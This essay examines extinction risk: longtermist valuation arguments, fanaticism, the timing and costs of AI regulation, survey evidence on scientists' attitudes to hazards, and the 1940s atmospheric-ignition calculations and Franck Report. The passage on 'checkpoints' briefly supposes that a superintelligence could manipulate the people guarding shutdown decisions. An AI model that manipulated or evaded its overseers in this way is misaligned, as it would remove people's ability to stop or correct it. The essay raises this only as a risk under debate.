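Many who worry about extinction are also concerned about the people who would never be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, even though it would kill few more people, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Bostrom and Ord built on this argument. If humanity lasted another million years, with eight billion people born every century, 80 trillion people would be born. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 80 million lives.

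Shulman and Thornley object that the argument could justify policies a democracy would not sustain. For example, it could justify heavy taxes for underground colonies whose residents would stay cut off from the world so they could rebuild it one day, and voters would remove a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley would rather let voters decide how much they care about future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, refuges would receive $1.65 billion a year.

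Thorstad doubts that biological risks are as large as Ord thinks. But in *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that the risk is high and that future people count fully, and finds that the high risk undermines the argument's conclusion.

Suppose each century of human life has value v and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, because humanity will probably not last long, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

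If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, they raise the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is this century plus the expected centuries after it. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether r is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the effort is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future it saves is shorter. If the reduction is instead a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

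The natural reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations enter a "time of perils" after inventing dangerous technology, and become safe if they survive it. Thorstad agrees that the argument could still work if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day, who should focus entirely on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend but might as well enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

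Thorstad doubts the danger will end so soon. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little detail on how that would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. He also notes that inventions meant to make people safer can be dangerous. A machine for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it, and Ord is among those who think developing one would be a mistake.

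But his argument has a large gap. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, which many people who worry about AI expect if it goes well. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Even modest doubt matters. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives a 10% chance to the two-century version, should value the effort at about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what it would be worth to someone certain of the bleak view.

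Thorstad has made the astronomical figures much harder to defend, and in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) he argues that three common errors of calculation inflate them further. But even in his bleakest model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, which is a great deal. The case for action based on the interests of people alive today doesn't depend on this dispute.

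### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In the last example, nearly all of the 1.7 centuries came from a possibility that the person considered unlikely. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" when tiny chances of enormous gains settle every decision. A project with a one in a billion chance of saving the 80 trillion future people has an expected value of 80,000 lives. Someone who strictly maximizes expected value would therefore choose it over a certain rescue of 10,000 people, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same person is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets their money by promising an enormous but very improbable reward.

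There are good reasons to refuse a project with a one in a billion chance of success. As with the collider estimates, a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than the event being estimated. It may also be unclear whether the project raises or lowers the risk. Trying many such projects doesn't help much either, since a thousand independent ones would have only a one in a million chance of a single success.

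These reasons are much weaker at 1%. A hundred independent precautions that each had a 1% chance of preventing a disaster would have a 63% chance of preventing at least one. People also routinely act on far smaller probabilities. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, roughly 1 in 8,000, and hardly anyone thinks it is fanatical to wear a seat belt. If we ignored probabilities as small as 1%, we would have to give up most public safety measures.

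But the 1% is the chance of the disaster, and the chance that a particular effort prevents it is much lower. A single researcher or donor might have a one in a hundred million chance of changing the outcome, and at those odds the objection has some force. It has less force against a government, which can pay for thousands of such efforts. If Shulman and Thornley's estimate is right, their package would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and they consider the benefits to people alive today enough to justify it.

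### Why waiting may not be safe

A precaution whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks might still be worth postponing, since people will know more in ten years. But the case for delay is weaker because extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can usually repeal a rule it regrets, and because safeguards can take years to build.

David Collingridge described a further difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The political theorist Langdon Winner, quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), also wrote in 1980 that the freedom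 to choose is greatest when people first introduce a technology and largely vanishes once they have invested in it.

Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to act early, but it also implies that early action will be poorly informed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply so fast the further ahead we look that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. That is a good objection to detailed rules for machines nobody has built, but a poor one to measures that help people learn or keep their options open, such as testing new systems, reporting accidents, and giving somebody the legal power to stop a dangerous project.

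Some sceptics reply that there will be plenty of chances to stop later. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe this as an argument from "checkpoints" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, let it run an economy without them, give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

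Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable because a superintelligence could manipulate the people guarding them. They have more confidence in the decision about whether to build one. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. If the group is right, the checkpoint argument is a reason to prepare now, because a checkpoint only works if somebody can recognise it and has the authority to stop.

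### What early action can cost

*Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests commercial aviation as a rough safety standard for AI. Flying has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and the paper treats that rate as the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. No developer could prove that a new system was that safe, because arguments contain mistakes far more often than one time in ten million. The standard also leaves out what people lose by going without the technology.

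Those losses can be large. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. If new technology would save a million lives a year, a five-year government delay would result in five million deaths. In the example at the start of this section, a 1% chance of disaster means 8.2 million expected deaths, so the delay would have to remove about 60% of the risk to be worthwhile. At 0.01%, the delay would cause about 60 times as many deaths as it could prevent. Someone who gives weight to future generations will calculate this differently, which is one reason people who agree about the probability can still disagree about a pause.

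Early rules can also give industry too much power. When a technology is new, the people who understand it best usually work for the companies selling it. Leach studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach describes how some kinds of regulation were dismissed at the hearings as unworkable or even anti-American. Large companies can also afford licences and costly safety tests more easily than small rivals can. Hearings alone can't show how far the industry shaped any law, but these suggest that lawmakers who act early will hear mostly from industry.

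Rules written before a risk is well understood may target the wrong thing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also worried about the burden on the state's AI companies, so the veto doesn't prove that the bill had the wrong target. But a rule based on a model's size assumes that size will remain a good indicator of danger.

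The more a measure takes away from people, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A ban or a long delay takes away much more than monitoring and research do, so it should require stronger evidence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often name a fourth drawback, which is that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's current risks. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks such as biased decisions and misinformation. It also argued that doom stories attract investment to AI companies and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, makes a milder complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while existing systems urgently need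 rules.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

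Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

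One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment did not find this difference, so the earlier result was probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

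These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them indifferent to the present. But the participants read a few headlines once, and the rating scales let them call every risk serious without choosing between them. A legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in the second experiment, but their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their finding leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying in a University of Zurich press release that debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present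 problems.

There is less evidence about institutions. Concern about extinction has attracted money and political time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to SB 1047 and to the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received, and argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. Swoboda and colleagues reply that politicians have not neglected present harms. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also see no evidence that doom stories caused the surge in generative AI investment, which reached $25.2 billion in 2023, and find the success of ChatGPT a better explanation.

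These examples show that governments can attend to both kinds of risk, but not how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. To find that out, researchers would have to trace where particular grants, staff and hours of legislative time would otherwise have gone.

Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them. Jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. If that holds more widely, public campaigns about extinction are unlikely to reduce support for other causes, but they may also attract little support themselves.

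Preventing human extinction and reducing AI's present harms compete more under some policies than others. Independent testing and accident reporting help with both. Removing biased material from training data does little to prevent a loss of control over AI, and shelters for survivors of a catastrophe don't help people wrongly refused loans by an algorithm.

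## What it would mean for scientists to be unconcerned

In 2000, Joy complained that scientists seemed unconcerned about the dangers of their own work. People who make this complaint may mean that the scientists think the danger is negligible, don't worry about it, rank it below other problems, or do nothing about it.

Thinking a risk is likely, worrying about it and acting on it don't always go together. A virologist might think a laboratory-made pandemic quite likely and not worry about it. Another might worry a great deal and still do nothing, because she can't think of anything that would help.

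### Four claims and how to test them

Researchers can ask scientists for a probability or a rating of the possible harm to find out whether they think a danger is negligible, but the answers are easy to misread. Someone who calls human extinction "very unlikely" may mean one chance in 10,000, which still comes to 820,000 expected deaths. Answers also depend on whether the question is about a scientist's own laboratory or the whole field. If one laboratory in a thousand could start a pandemic, scientists in the other 999 can truthfully say that their work could not, even though the field is dangerous.

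Researchers mostly have to ask scientists how worried they are or how often they think about a danger. Calm answers don't prove carelessness, since a good pilot goes through the safety checklist without feeling afraid. Scientists may also claim more worry than they feel because it sounds responsible. Some have barely heard of the danger. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, cites research in countries including Britain, Kenya and Ukraine, which found that practising life scientists knew little about how others might misuse their work. Scientists who have never thought about a danger don't worry about it, but they haven't judged it negligible either. If a survey explains the danger and then asks for a rating, it may record an opinion they have only just formed.

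Rankings come from asking people to put problems in order or divide a budget between them, so a low rank does not imply a lack of concern. *Climate action failure highlighted as leading global risk* (Wynes, Garard and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys in which scientists and business experts considered climate risks the most important while COVID-19 was still a threat. This does not imply that those scientists were unconcerned about COVID-19. Similarly, a biologist who ranks engineered pandemics fifth among global problems may still want governments to spend billions on preventing them.

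The claim that scientists do nothing is about conduct, so the best evidence is the precautions they took, the projects they dropped and the warnings they gave. But a scientist may take precautions only because a funder insists on them. A record with few worrying experiments is also ambiguous. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the United States spent billions more on biodefence research after 2001, yet people kept citing the same few experiments as worrying. A director at the National Institutes of Health reportedly said that in recent decades none of the research it funded had later been judged improper to fund or publish. Nearly all of the work may have been safe, but reviewers may also have missed some of the danger, because the proposed rules for overseeing it did not specify how they should weigh possible harms against benefits.

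### Studying a hazard and creating one

Scientists' response to climate change seems to easily refute the idea that they are unconcerned. Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 researchers for a 2024 article in *Nature Climate Change*. According to the University of Amsterdam, which led the study, 83% were "quite a bit" or "a great deal" worried about climate change. Many also reported acting on it, with about 69% driving less, 51% flying less, 29% having taken part in climate advocacy and 10% having engaged in civil disobedience. Worried people were probably more willing to answer such a survey, so the true figures for all scientists may be lower.

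But these researchers were mostly worried about something their own research does not cause. The survey covered every discipline, and even climate researchers do not cause climate change by studying it. A climate researcher who warns the public gives people a reason to fund more climate research, while a virologist who warns that her own experiments could start a pandemic gives them a reason to stop her work. The climate researcher would probably speak out more, even if both were equally worried.

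The survey also shows that the public may see little of respondents' worry. About three times as many respondents said they were worried as had taken part in advocacy. Dablander and colleagues found that a lack of time, skills and opportunities held researchers back, as did fear of losing credibility. If so many worried scientists stay out of advocacy even on climate change, silence from people working on risky technologies is weak evidence that they aren't worried.

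### What life scientists say about their own work

Biologists call research "dual-use" if it has a good purpose but could also help someone cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed some of the association's life scientists about such research. *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009) describes questions about the scientists' awareness and attitudes, the safeguards they might support and any steps they were already taking. This is better than asking about worry alone, because it can identify scientists who worry but do nothing, as well as those who calmly take precautions. However, the survey included only association members, and people who join a general scientific society may be more interested than most in how science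 affects the world.

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) compared what life scientists do with what they think their colleagues should do. In early 2022 they contacted 347 people at a prestigious American university and analysed answers from 127, all of whom altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most answered questions about only one kind of risk: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, or published results that help someone cause harm.

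When asked how much harm their own laboratory could cause if they weren't careful, 71 of 91 people answered none or a small amount. They may well have been right, since only four people surveyed worked at the second-highest containment level, nobody worked at the highest, and only 15 of 96 worked in laboratories that handled airborne pathogens.

Greene and colleagues asked scientists how often a typical scientist in their field should consider the risk, and how often they considered it themselves. Across the three kinds of risk, only 17 of 84 respondents considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should. For deliberate misuse, the figure was two of 31. Yet 82% of those asked about deliberate misuse agreed, at least slightly, that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it.

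Training probably explains part of this. About 70% of those asked had received training focused on laboratory accidents, compared with 13% for deliberate misuse and 7% for the release of dangerous information. Most respondents also thought that career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference. These people accept that the risk is partly their responsibility but rarely think about it. However, the groups were small and all from one university. It is also easy to say in a survey that scientists should think about safety every week, so those answers may overstate respondents' concern.

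An average across all life scientists may also fail to reflect those whose work is most relevant to the risk. In a Swiss study, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, awareness of misuse was greatest among scientists who worked with harmful agents such as influenza virus and among some synthetic biologists. They said they already considered biosecurity when planning experiments and often discussed it with colleagues. Participants in other areas of biology thought awareness was low among their peers, students and even biosafety officers.

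### Fifteen interviews about catastrophe

In interviews for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) heard similar complaints about colleagues. They spoke to 15 people for 30 to 80 minutes each, about half of them working on AI and half on biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields, and four fifths worked in the United States.

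Nathan and Hyams were most struck by what they call the "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding things and making them work, which can leave little curiosity about rules and politics. One senior AI researcher wished he didn't have to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist thought governance was necessary but left it to people with a passion for it. Neither was saying that the danger was negligible. The AI researcher's distress suggests he thought something was at stake, although he may simply have disliked the politics.

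Money has a similar effect. Several interviewees said that technical work paid best, so the best problem-solvers did that instead of policy work. One described people with technical skills leaving Washington for California for the salaries.

Many of the interviewees presented themselves as exceptions. One said that most people advancing AI capabilities would oppose any governance of their research. A leading biologist said that some colleagues "generally don't want to be governed", but also complained that scientists couldn't get anyone else to govern them. The interviewees themselves, however, discussed detailed proposals, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and changing what journals publish about dangerous research.

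They often focused on a neighbouring field. One researcher, used to the safety norms in DNA synthesis, was "amazed" to find none in the design of new proteins. Nathan and Hyams see this as a problem because of Collingridge's dilemma. The people who could steer a technology while it is new tend to ignore the chance, and those who worry about it work in neighbouring fields, where they have little influence over it.

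Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for why so many scientists think they are unusual. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, so each misjudges the rest. Or the interviewees may be right about their colleagues, and the study may have attracted the few who hold opinions.

Both explanations would produce the same interviews. Suppose 60 of the 100 scientists in a field are worried but hardly ever mention it. Each of the 60 would think that few colleagues were worried. Now suppose only 20 are worried, and a researcher who wants to talk about catastrophe mostly finds those 20. They would describe their colleagues in the same way, but they would be correct. To find out which explanation is true, someone would have to ask a representative sample of scientists both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

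Nathan and Hyams warn against generalising from either explanation without further study. They recruited people through their own contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations, so selection probably played some part. It can't have been complete, since the sample included people who admitted that policy bored them.

### Experts on chemicals, nuclear waste and nanotechnology

Researchers have surveyed far more scientists about ordinary hazards. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312 replies. The respondents were fairly relaxed about chemical risks. About 93% agreed that chemicals had done more good than harm for people's health, and few rated any hazard other than smoking and asbestos as high-risk.

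But their views varied with their employer. The table compares them with American toxicologists from an earlier survey of 170, which Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise in *Intuitive Toxicology*.

| Share of toxicologists who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, it can be assumed to do so in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
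| The same statement (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

In Britain, toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when the tests found cancer. In that case, the industry toxicologists' agreement fell by 22 percentage points, while the academics' hardly changed. Some industry toxicologists seem to have discounted results that would hurt their employers. However, agreement among government toxicologists also fell by about 15 points, and the gap between industry and universities on the cancer question could be chance in the British sample. Women made up a larger share of the academics than of the industry scientists, and they gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards. Slovic and colleagues conclude that employers matter, but it will take more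 research to separate the causes.

The University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour but industry workers more reluctant* (2025) reports a wider gap in a survey of 166 scientists in 27 countries. Of these, 97% agreed that chemical pollution can affect how wildlife behaves. But only 30% of those in industry, which would bear the cost of new tests, thought regulators should consider behavioural tests when judging a chemical's safety, compared with 80% of academics and 91% of government scientists. A survey that asked only whether the hazard existed would have missed this disagreement over what to do about it.

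Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste for *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than consultants and those in federal organisations or private laboratories. These differences were statistically significant, but even quite small differences can be significant in a sample that large.

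The physicists may have been calmer because they understood radiation better. They may also have been more comfortable with nuclear technology from the start, or reluctant to think badly of something their own field had produced. The survey can't show which, and the same uncertainty applies to any finding that the people closest to a technology fear it least.

Researchers who work on a technology are sometimes more worried about it than the public is. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared 363 of the most cited American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 members of the public and found that the researchers were more worried about pollution and new health problems. More than 30% of the researchers thought nanotechnology might harm human health, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). Scheufele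 explained that the researchers were pointing to a lack of research on these risks, rather than to known problems.

The researchers were less worried than the public about the other five risks in the survey. One was self-replicating robots, the danger that had alarmed Joy and the only one on the list that resembles an extinction risk. According to the NSF, the American science agency that helped fund the study, about one in ten members of the public considered tiny robots a risk, compared with about one in twenty researchers. The scientists were therefore more concerned than the public about pollution, an everyday hazard, but less concerned about an extreme one, so asking them about only one of the two would have given an incomplete picture of their views.

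Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. A disagreement between the two groups therefore does not by itself show that the experts are right. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones often compared groups that differed in other ways known to affect views of risk. If two thirds of the experts are men and half of the public are, for example, part of any difference may come from sex rather than knowledge.

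*An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found only one earlier study that had tested the accuracy of both groups' judgments of risk. That study's 15 experts estimated the number of deaths from various causes more accurately than members of the public did, but 15 people are too few to settle the matter. The lack of testing is a good reason to doubt claims that experts are generally better judges of risk, but it is not evidence that toxicologists know no more than anyone else about toxic chemicals.

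### Why these findings may not carry over to extinction

Scientists who judge everyday hazards can check their judgments against evidence. A toxicologist can expose rats to a chemical or count cancers among factory workers. There are no past human extinctions to learn from, so even a specialist who is excellent at judging ordinary risks may be no better than other people at judging the risk of extinction.

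The kind of expertise differs too. Toxicologists study harm, while most AI researchers and virologists know how to make a system work or how a virus reproduces. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires knowing how governments would respond, how long survivors could last, and what other people would do with the technology. These researchers' knowledge is most useful on narrower questions, such as what an AI system could soon do or how a virus might become easier to catch.

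Ordinary risk ratings also measure extreme outcomes poorly. Slovic and colleagues asked about the health risk to "the average exposed citizen", on a scale from almost none to high. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would raise an average citizen's chance of dying about as much as road accidents do in the United States, so a toxicologist could reasonably rate the two the same. The scale doesn't distinguish between losing some people every year and losing everyone at once. Nathan and Hyams add that people are poor at thinking about unlikely but enormous disasters, and tend either to dismiss them or to become obsessed with them.

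Values and employers may well influence scientists' judgments about extinction too. Neil and colleagues call the gap between industry toxicologists and the others a natural result of ambiguous science. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values affect scientists' judgments of risk most at the limits of their expertise. The evidence on extinction is more ambiguous than any study of rats, so these influences should be at least as strong there. Their direction is harder to predict. Based on the toxicologists, one would expect people who work for AI companies to play down the danger, yet the heads of three such companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

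## How physicists and biologists have responded to dangers of their own making

Surveys and interviews record what scientists say about danger, but physics and biology also have a long record of what scientists did when a danger appeared in their own work. The four best-known episodes have all occurred since 1942. In two of them, scientists feared a danger that might end the human species. One was an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, which turned out to be impossible, and the other was mirror life, which nobody has yet made. The other two dangers threatened cities or, at worst, a large share of humanity.

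### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to discuss whether an atomic bomb would work. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), tradition has it that they soon decided it would and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei (fission), while a hydrogen bomb uses the heat of a fission explosion to join light nuclei (fusion), which releases far more energy.

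Edward Teller, who was already keen on the hydrogen bomb, asked what the heat of a nuclear explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse. If the energy they released made the neighbouring air fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the planet and kill everyone.

Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, described what followed in a 1991 interview in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Oppenheimer called the reaction "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that it was "incredibly unlikely", and he thought that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. Work on the bomb continued while he checked. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press on in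 case Germany built a bomb first.

The best-known version of the calculation is report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. The physicists at Trinity therefore relied on Bethe's work and other wartime calculations.

Konopinski and his colleagues reasoned that a fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the surrounding air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei fused whenever they touched. They also assumed that the energy released stayed where it could do most harm. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

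The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced by Horgan, notes that at the most dangerous temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But that temperature was around 100 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air, because in a small pocket the fusion products would fly out before giving up their energy. The calculation used a sphere with a radius of about 57 metres. Heating it to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Bethe pointed to another safeguard in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020. The parts of a bomb that don't explode weigh many times more than those that do, so the material around the bomb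 stays much cooler than its core.

In a larger pocket, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more of their energy. Physicists call this Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton. The oceans worried the group less. In a recording on Web of Stories, Teller recalls that the heavy hydrogen nuclei in seawater could react but are too sparse.

In the summary of their report, Konopinski and his colleagues called a chain reaction in air impossible, but at the end they mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

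### The "three in a million" figure

Many accounts of this episode give the chance of destroying the world as three in a million, which was reportedly the highest risk Compton would accept rather than the calculated one. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article as saying that Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Horgan gives the chance as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

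In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin*, and Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe also thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus casts doubt on much of her account of the interview, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

LA-602 can't be the source of the number, because it was written after the war and compares energy gained with energy lost without giving a probability. Any honest probability would have had to come from the chance that the calculation was wrong, a point Ord and his colleagues later made about particle colliders. Bethe was right that the air either can burn or can't, but in 1942 the physicists did not know all the relevant physics. Weapons scientists later overlooked an important nuclear reaction before the Castle Bravo test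 in 1954. The atmospheric calculation was better protected against such mistakes because it assumed the worst wherever the physics was unknown.

If Compton did accept a risk of nearly three in a million, the expected death toll was close to 7,000, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, none of whom had any say in the decision.

It is uncertain how worried the scientists remained. Bethe said his only fear at Trinity was that the bomb would fail, but Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down the concern there had been in 1945. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which his colleagues understood as a joke. But when the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, a senior adviser to the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

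The clearest objection came from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics outside the project, who wrote to Bethe in 1946 after hearing about plans to explode a bomb underwater. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He mostly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless.

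The tests went ahead, and physicists repeated the calculation more than once. Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo it from first principles, and in 1951 they reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times that of the largest ever exploded.

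### The protests of 1945

Scientists argued for much longer about the danger of a bomb that worked as intended. By 1944 many on the project had become less afraid of a German bomb and more afraid of a postwar arms race. They were concentrated at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, explains that the main problems there had largely been solved, which left people time to discuss what came next. At Los Alamos, where staff were racing to assemble the bombs, few asked whether they should continue. Joseph Rotblat was an exception, and he left. Richard Feynman said decades later that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

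In June 1945 seven Chicago scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned the US government about the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, as they once could. They argued that the United States could not keep the physics secret or corner the world's uranium, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They expected other countries to take three or four years to catch up with the United States, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

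The Franck group feared the destruction of cities and "total mutual destruction" between nations, but did not warn of human extinction. They thought that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack. They expected that within ten years a single bomb could destroy over ten square miles of a city. Russell and Einstein warned of the end of the human race a decade after the Franck group wrote, following the development of the hydrogen bomb.

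The most important objectors were other scientists. Five days after the Franck Report, a panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi advised the government on the same question. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also claimed no special competence in political or military problems. Franck's group had been modest about its authority too, but felt a duty to speak because so few people knew the bomb existed.

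Compton had already attached a note to the Franck Report. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he complained that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. The Franck Report had in fact discussed saving American lives and concluded that the loss of trust might outweigh that benefit. Franck took the report to Washington to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Nobody is certain that Stimson ever read it.

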